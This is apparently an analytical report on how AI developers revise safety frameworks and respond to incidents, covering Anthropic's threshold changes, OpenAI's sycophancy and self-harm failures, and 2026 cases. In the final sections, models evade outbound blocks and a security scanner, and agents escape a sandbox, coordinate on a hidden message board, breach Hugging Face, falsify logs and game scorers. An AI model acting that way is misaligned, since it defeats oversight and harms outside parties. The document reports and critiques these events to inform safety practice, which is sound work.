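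Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that test results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave unclear results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but evidence this uncertain could not persuade them.

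The second reason was that governments were prioritising competitiveness and growth, and the American federal government had made little progress on AI safety. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited RAND, an American research organisation, which considers its top level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

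Karnofsky, who led the revision and had argued for it for about a year, defends it more forcefully. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. They were meant to push companies to work harder on safeguards, try out practices that could later become law, and build agreement about the risks. Karnofsky never saw a voluntary pause as one of their main goals. The policies had some success. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak without the policy, because protecting them required cooperation from many teams with other priorities.

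Karnofsky argues that the same pressure became harmful with ASL-4. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for the company to be secure against states by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to a five-kilometre race, in which a runner will go faster by trying for a personal best than for the world record.

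Karnofsky's most important argument is that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude from tests that models lacked the relevant abilities, and that safeguards were on track. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown, which could have done the company great damage. Karnofsky does not think the pressure led to any unreasonable decisions, but wanted to remove it.

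GovAI's analysts were initially rather negative about the revision but became more positive as they studied it. Williams and Freund agree that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a threshold had been reached. They also think it better to admit a constraint than to retain a promise the company would not honour, and they value the new Risk Reports, especially for covering models in internal use. But they expect dropping the commitment to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a more credible alarm than a report in which the company admits high risk but defends the release. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

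The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is more critical. It counts the promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned, and raises the question of how much the company benefited from people who had relied on them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but objects to treating every relaxation as dishonourable, because that would make companies afraid to admit mistakes.

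The argument about pressure is a convincing diagnosis, but Anthropic could instead have kept the consequences of crossing a threshold and let an independent body decide whether a model had crossed it. It recommends something similar for the industry, where it would like third parties to judge developers' safety arguments. Removing the consequences makes an honest answer easier to give, but it also makes the answer matter less, and the point of setting a risk acceptance criterion in advance is that it still applies when it is inconvenient.

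Karnofsky denied that the change was a response to high risk from current models, and said it corrected design flaws. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Karnofsky wished the change had come sooner, and argued that waiting until the last possible moment would have encouraged other developers to abandon their rules too.

### Five wordings of one threshold

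Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more than any other. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic acknowledged that by February 2026 it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the lower level. Version 3.0 then kept a single threshold based on the higher level, the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

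In April 2026 Anthropic clarified the wording after readers pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could refer to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose capabilities, which it said it had always meant. This is harder to achieve, since doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily make the field advance twice as fast.

Anthropic gives an example in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year. The effective scale of AI then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year, or 9 × 9 = 81 times over two normal years. The rate of progress has doubled when a single year brings growth of about 81 times.

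The July revision narrowed the threshold. If growth in computing power slowed and AI tools made up the difference, overall progress would continue at its old pace. That would be dramatically faster than progress without the tools, but Anthropic decided that it would not count. The threshold is supposed to identify the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and a steady overall pace gives no strong reason to expect that. Under the current version, the pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Separately, a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a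 competitive cost.

The change is defensible on its merits, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August devotes a section to it. But it took effect on 8 July, when the company was already close to the threshold. In the report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, recounts that METR saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean growth of about 76 times in a year, compared with the 81 times needed to reach the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the revision, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

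On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, because much of its evidence lags behind the research it measures. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. The announcement appeared in an amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

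This gives some support to Karnofsky's argument. Once crossing the threshold no longer meant a pause, Anthropic declared that it had crossed it, relying on a forecast when it could have waited for proof. But a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things, so the new policy may not be the only reason for the declaration. The forecasts are not public, so outsiders cannot check them.

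If a model crosses the threshold, the current policy commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment, but does not automatically require it to stop. However, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. The April revision had made explicit that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues for slowing down. The release pause shows that a company can act cautiously without a rule requiring it, but the company can also end such a pause whenever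 it likes.

Anthropic has said much less about the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which it revised in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now crosses the threshold if it can stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and use a new weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic did not say in its changelog whether the revision made the threshold easier or harder to reach.

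### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI made its largest revision in April 2025, sixteen months after its first framework. It cut its four levels of risk to two, removed persuasion, and allowed itself to respond to competitors' weaker safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the changes to the company's own testing, outside experts and lessons from the field. It adds that OpenAI could now improve models more often without major new training runs, so it needed automated tests that could keep up.

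Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk. Now it can release a model with High capability if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the danger. Goldman and Kahn reported this as a loosening, but the old rule had a serious flaw. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two versions, explains that OpenAI had planned to measure the remaining risk by running its capability tests on models with their safeguards switched on. A model that refused to answer would look safe, even if any determined user could get around the refusal. OpenAI must now consider how robust the safeguards are, although it does not say how much assurance is enough.

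The comparison finds other improvements, including a much fuller treatment of misaligned models in internal use, which the first framework had covered in one sentence. It also finds the new version weaker in some respects. OpenAI had promised that independent auditors would check its results, a promise the essay says it ignored. It now seeks outside review only when it thinks a release warrants it. OpenAI had also planned to forecast when models would reach a threshold so that safeguards would be ready in time, but the new version hardly mentions forecasting. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions given additional training for a particular task.

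OpenAI's removal of the first framework's category for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified, attracted less attention but matters for hazard analysis. The comparison supports the removal on the grounds that the category never made sense and OpenAI had not acted on it. That may be right about the category, but OpenAI did not replace it with a method of searching for unlisted dangers, the part of risk management on which Stelling and colleagues later found most companies close to zero.

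*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* gives another reason to regret the loss of the Low and Medium levels. Although they triggered few restrictions, they let observers track a model's progress towards the dangerous levels. Google DeepMind did the opposite a year later, adding levels below its critical ones.

How far competition drove the revision is hard to establish. The clause about rivals shows that OpenAI was thinking about competition, and critics such as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute saw a race to the bottom. The evidence on persuasion is more balanced. A safety researcher unaffiliated with OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the risk is difficult to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon, and the comparison's author also supported removing persuasion. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that it would be troubling if companies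 gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be "inching up" on them.

The governance framework of May 2026 had a simpler cause, the new legal requirements that OpenAI wrote it to address.

### Google DeepMind mostly adds

Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times since May 2024. In February 2025 it recommended a level of security for each threshold and began to address models that might deceive their overseers. In September 2025 it added its threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. In April 2026 it added the lower levels for significant but less severe risks.

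Google DeepMind has fewer recorded retreats than the other two companies, partly because its framework gave it more discretion from the start. It can move its alert thresholds and choose some safeguards late without rewriting the framework. When a company publishes a revision, outsiders can at least see when it was made and compare the old and new texts.

### Accidents and approaching limits

Before August 2026, no framework revision followed an accident, as each would if developers practised fly-fix-fly. The closest case was in 2024, when Anthropic missed a deadline because it failed to follow the procedure. It responded partly by improving its tests and partly by changing the rule so that the same delay would no longer break it. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first evidence about Astra, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework.

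No accident prompted the earlier revisions, but this is weak evidence of foresight. The frameworks deal with catastrophes, and none had happened, so even a company that revised its rules for purely commercial reasons would have had no accident to cite.

Revising a threshold as models approach it is also natural. Developers learn most about an ability once a model nearly has it, and a limit written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. A system safety engineer would expect the hazard analysis to change as the design becomes clearer. Anthropic seems to have real difficulty defining automated research, and its explanations are detailed enough for others to dispute.

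Better knowledge is a weaker explanation for the direction of the changes. If it were the only cause, some revisions made as models neared a threshold should have made the threshold easier to reach or its safeguards harder to satisfy. In the clearest cases from Anthropic, whose log is the most complete, the revisions relaxed the requirements instead. Anthropic excluded more insiders just before ASL-3 applied, dropped the lower research threshold when it could barely rule it out, and narrowed the remaining one when progress had almost doubled. The May 2026 weapons revision may be an exception, and in November Anthropic did declare a threshold met based on a forecast. Still, it is hard to attribute three relaxations at such convenient times to chance, even if each had a respectable argument.

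Developers could make it possible to tell the two explanations apart by delaying the effect of relaxed rules. A company that found a fault in a threshold or safeguard would publish the correction at once but still judge any model already in testing by the old text. Under this rule, Anthropic could have made the same argument about insiders in May 2025, but it would have had to meet the stricter reading of ASL-3 for Opus 4 or delay the release.

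## How have harms to ordinary users changed the tests?

Harms to ordinary users have led OpenAI to add release tests for flattery, emotional dependence, psychosis and long conversations about suicide. It added most of them after something had gone wrong, and built several from conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Such tests are called incident-derived evaluations. The safety frameworks mostly omit these harms, but because the harms have actually happened, the sequence of release, failure and repair is easier to follow than it is for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

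### The update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users got by default. Everyone had it by the next day, and many complained that it had become absurdly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

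The update had done well in the checks before its release. Automated tests measured its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although they also included questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

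Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also spent time talking to it, and some felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI says that these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a different account in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss its sycophancy. If so, staff had named the hazard before release. In both accounts, the favourable user data outweighed these concerns. Users in the A/B test had also been more likely to return daily, an important measure of success at OpenAI by then.

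The update combined several changes to training, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The chemical reactor in Leveson's example failed in much the same way, with every part working as intended. OpenAI tested the model with all the changes combined, but it had no test for sycophancy.

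OpenAI acted quickly, changing the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user data looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first. The software developer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that tracks test results, lists sycophancy scores (lower is better) of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main version of its successor, GPT-5.

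However, the March version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Sycophancy was also a known danger. A researcher had described "sycophant models" in 2021, Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's own rules for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI could have built such a test before the failure in April 2025.

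### Suicide and emotional dependence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later talked to it about suicide. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested he call a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended, and its last messages included practical instructions.

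The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that the company's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) adds that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material, and had chosen not to apply it to conversations about self-harm.

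Since early 2023, OpenAI had been training its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to direct people to help. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the lawsuit, it acknowledged that this training could wear off during a long conversation. A model might give the number of a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that it should have withheld. OpenAI also admitted that its automatic filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

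OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. These questions are for the courts. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). More suits followed in June and October, including one that Tech Justice Law, a group representing the plaintiffs, filed over the death of a 15-year-old.

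The lawsuits don't establish how often such harm occurs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million people a week. This is an estimate of how many people in danger use ChatGPT, not of how many it harms or helps.

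### The new tests and their results

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine lawsuit. The controls can notify parents if their child appears to be planning self-harm. OpenAI also planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking.

On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model with the help of more than 170 clinicians, and later that month it added two tests to the standard set it runs before a release. One covers delusions, psychosis and mania, and the other covers emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), neither test existed when the company launched the August version of the model. The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave these percentages of acceptable answers for three successive default models:

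| Test | GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October | GPT-5.1, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 25 | 94 | 88 |
| Emotional reliance | 69 | 99 | 95 |
| Signs of intent to self-harm | 89 | 89 | 91 |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 86 | 94 | 95 |

OpenAI had chosen the test conversations because its existing models handled them badly, so those models were bound to score low and the October improvement looks enormous. The tests were also still changing. In October OpenAI had given the August model's score for emotional reliance as 51 per cent, not 69. Clinicians who compared the October model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers, depending on the subject. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

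GPT-5 Thinking, the model meant to take over difficult conversations, gave acceptable answers to only 47 per cent of the questions about delusions, psychosis and mania. The August default model did worse, so sending people to GPT-5 Thinking probably helped. But OpenAI had chosen it as a safeguard before measuring how well it handled such questions.

The November results also help show whether the new tests can stop a release. GPT-5.1 did worse than its predecessor on both, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI called the declines slight and noted that the model seemed to handle mental health conversations a little better in early trials with real users. The trials pointed to a decline on emotional reliance, as the tests had. All these measurements were very uncertain, so the decision may have been reasonable. But OpenAI published no minimum score, so it is hard to say what result would have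 delayed the launch.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced tests that simulate long conversations, to address the weakness it had admitted after Raine's death (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). Earlier tests gave the model a fixed dialogue, and only its last reply was scored. In the new ones, a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, and every reply is scored. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model's replies followed OpenAI's policy 99.9 per cent of the time in conversations about delusions, psychosis and mania, and 91.3 per cent of the time in those about self-harm, compared with 97.6 per cent on self-harm for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI considered the new model comparable to its immediate predecessor and saw no increase in undesirable replies during trials with users.

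In *GPT 5.5*, the AI commentator thezvi objects that the mental health tests for the main GPT-5.5 model measure only whether it broke policy. A reply can follow policy and still fail to help a person in danger.

Later tests still use difficult cases from real use, but they cover a much wider range of situations than repeats of one accident. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent, and gave the model information about warning signs from earlier chats. OpenAI also tested six kinds of risk to users under 18, including eating disorders and emotional reliance.

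### What OpenAI had known beforehand

OpenAI's court filing calls Raine's use of ChatGPT "unforeseeable", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The company's own history makes it hard to accept that the general danger was unforeseeable.

In 2020, OpenAI supplied the model behind Replika, an AI companion app, and some users told one another that they relied on their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's model answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI eventually stopped working with Replika and prohibited developers from using its models for adult content.

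OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) discussed the risk that people would become emotionally dependent on the model. *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* quoted the card's observation that testers had used language that might indicate they were forming connections with the model. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this does not show that heavy use was the cause.

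Similar cases had also involved other companies' products. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, a second family sued in December, alleging that one of its chatbots had told a 17-year-old that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

The loss of safeguards over a long conversation is a more specific hazard, and the record on it is less damning. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, made threats and declarations of love during long conversations in 2023, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. OpenAI therefore had some warning that long conversations were risky, and an example of a design control. But outside researchers had also neglected the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that a study of chatbots'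 answers to questions about suicide, published around the time of the Raine suit, had not tested conversations with several exchanges.

Early in 2025, OpenAI also wasn't checking its users' conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. One of the company's first signs of trouble came in March, when Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did.

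### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI had a failure of a different kind in July 2025, caused by its model's instructions. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and made other antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI began deleting the posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it. Four days later it apologised and explained that a software update had given Grok faulty instructions for 16 hours. Grok was supposed to be unafraid of causing offence and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, so it repeated the views of extremists. xAI removed the instructions and reworked the system.

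Two months earlier, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish them, require a review before employees could change them and monitor Grok around the clock. These measures controlled who could change the instructions but did not ensure that anyone would find out how new instructions affected the model. xAI might have found out by trying them on a collection of hostile posts. There had been a clear warning in 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot within a day of its release because users had taught it to repeat racist remarks.

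### The five tests applied

| Test | Flattering update | Suicide and dependence | Grok's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone name the hazard first? | Yes, outsiders and OpenAI | Yes, OpenAI staff from 2020 | Yes, after Tay |
| Was the search systematic? | No, the release tests omitted it | No, psychosis and dependence had no release test | xAI described none |
| Was there a limit set in advance? | No | None published | None published |
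| Did the analysis change the design or schedule? | No, the launch went ahead despite testers' unease | In part, through early refusal training | No sign that it did |
| Did the fix cover the whole class? | In part, since the restored version was also sycophantic | Increasingly, through tests of other kinds of distress | Unclear |

In all three cases, people had recognised the general danger in advance, which developers often describe as the hardest part of hazard analysis. The failures came later, when someone had to turn that knowledge into a test that could delay a release. The repairs to OpenAI's mental health tests have gone furthest beyond the original failure, but the company still publishes no limit on how much risk it will accept.

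### Hard to predict, quick to correct?

OpenAI argues that it cannot predict every problem. It says that it tests extensively before release for the severe risks in its safety framework, but that for subtler problems "real-world use helps us spot problems", which it can then move quickly to fix. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework that same April and now treats it much as it treats these subtler problems.

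This is a reasonable defence for many faults in a chatbot's personality, because it is hard to predict how several changes to training will combine. OpenAI also withdrew the April update within days. But the defence is weaker for this fault, because Anthropic had already shown how to test for it.

Quick correction also depends on noticing the harm. People who found the flattery ridiculous complained at once, but someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe may rate it highly and come back every day. Some of the people in greatest danger could therefore look like satisfied customers in the user data that OpenAI relied on. Serious crises are also so rare that a small trial may include hardly any, while a full release reaches hundreds of thousands of people in distress.

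For suicide, the correction took months. Raine died in April, OpenAI released a less validating default model in August, and it published results for new long-conversation tests in late October. Commercial pressure continued meanwhile. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily use by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

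Even a much faster fix could not have helped someone who had already died. OpenAI's framework covers irreversible harm only when it is far larger than one death, whereas a system safety engineer would from the start include a single death among the losses to prevent.

OpenAI had anticipated the danger of suicide and had been training models to handle it for more than two years. But it had no test of whether that training still worked in the long, private conversations people were already having. It now runs such tests with simulated users, and could have done so before anyone was at risk.

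## What did the 2026 failures during internal use and testing reveal?

The 2026 failures revealed that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, and that a safety test can itself cause the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that a model had broken into someone else's computer systems during testing. OpenAI has published the most detail. It described one case in which it stopped a misbehaving model early and another in which staff saw warning signs and let the work continue.

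### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods. In May, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A few staff used the model under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured.

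Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one kept trying. In one task, staff told it to report its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on called for submissions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the block on outside access and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries credited it. The leak did little harm, but confidential material would have been just as hard to take back.

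In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. After a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its actions to get past the scanner and told the user about this. OpenAI's controls had mostly checked one action at a time, and each step here could look acceptable even though the whole sequence was not.

OpenAI calls these failures novel, though its April 2025 framework had warned of the general hazard that a model acting alone for long periods might bypass its sandbox. The company apparently had no test long enough to produce this behaviour.

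OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, gave users a better view of what it was doing, and added a monitor that follows entire sessions and can pause them. Staff then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it could reach on a machine, but the command timed out and had no effect. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

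OpenAI followed a careful version of fly-fix-fly. It limited the number of users, monitored the model, stopped when it found problems and checked the fix before resuming. The evaluations built from incidents also seem valid, because OpenAI found that models that did better on them behaved more safely in use. The replay is weaker evidence, since it covered only situations that had already gone wrong.

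On the day OpenAI published this account, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face breach

The models broke in while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model, which was about the size of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol, to be highly persistent. It ran many copies of the model as agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

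The dates below come from two documents OpenAI published on 26 August, its technical report on the incident and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another during training, and later reached the internet | An internal team noticed an agent doing both late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared software service during an ExploitGym run | Staff on call investigated an alert, traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
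| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the break-in, closed the known routes, rebuilt the service and restarted cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | | After Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters | Staff responded to an alert, stopped the test, connected it to Hugging Face and disclosed OpenAI's role |
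| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives and locked away their weights |

The decision on 27 June to let the run continue looks worst in hindsight, because the staff on call already knew that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Mylius's 2025 hazard analysis had listed a similar failure, in which a security team detects a problem but delays the shutdown. OpenAI has not explained why the staff thought the run could continue.

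The July repair addressed only one cause, as new counterweights in the Atlas silos would have. Staff blocked the weakness that the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. Shortly after midnight that night, agents reached the internet by another route.

An earlier response to the signs missed in May might have changed the research model as well as closing a gap in its containment, because the model was still in training while the first message board existed. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and shared data without permission during the run. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur.

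By July the agents were working on a large scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

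The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. Many had impossible tasks and looked for a way to make the automatic scorer accept an answer anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, while a few refused. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, and OpenAI found that none of this improved their scores.

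### Why monitoring did not cover the test

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the classifiers and standing instructions that serve as safeguards in its products, because they could have hidden what a model was able to do.

This does not explain the lack of a monitor, because a monitor can watch for escape without lowering a model's score. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It had concentrated them on internal use of its best models and on major training runs, which OpenAI says it considered the riskiest work because those models could reach tools, sensitive systems and networks. The monitors did not cover the July evaluations. Staff had assumed that the sandbox would contain the agents, so they gave less attention to what the agents might do if they escaped.

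OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is probably true of this attack, but the company studied what happened and then improved its monitors' ability to recognise such behaviour, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitors it had in June would have performed.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified small parts of the record to make it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the investigators and the monitors were looking at different records.

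### Who examined the missed signals?

The outside investigators did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings. Their work mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. They spent six days at OpenAI, studied about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment apart from free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions except where the report notes it. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's main findings, but the public account of who knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI.

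OpenAI is fairly frank in that account, admitting that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident and that some signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The same sentence in the technical report has "could" instead of "should". According to both documents, the leaders handling the July outage and deciding whether to restart did not realise that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant, although a team had seen it in May and on-call staff had seen it in June.

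OpenAI was still reviewing these decisions when it published. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants developers to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

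### The test was the dangerous operation

OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out how dangerous its models were and which safeguards they would need before release, but many of the features that made the test informative also made it hazardous.

| Feature of the test | Why it was useful | How it added to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer safeguards | The score reflected the model's full ability | Fewer barriers stood between a bad decision and harm |
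| Very long reasoning | Testers could find the upper limit of that ability | The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board |
| Very hard tasks | They could challenge the strongest models | Of 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board |
| A shared software service | Agents could install the tools they needed | It connected agents that were supposed to be isolated, and gave them a way out |

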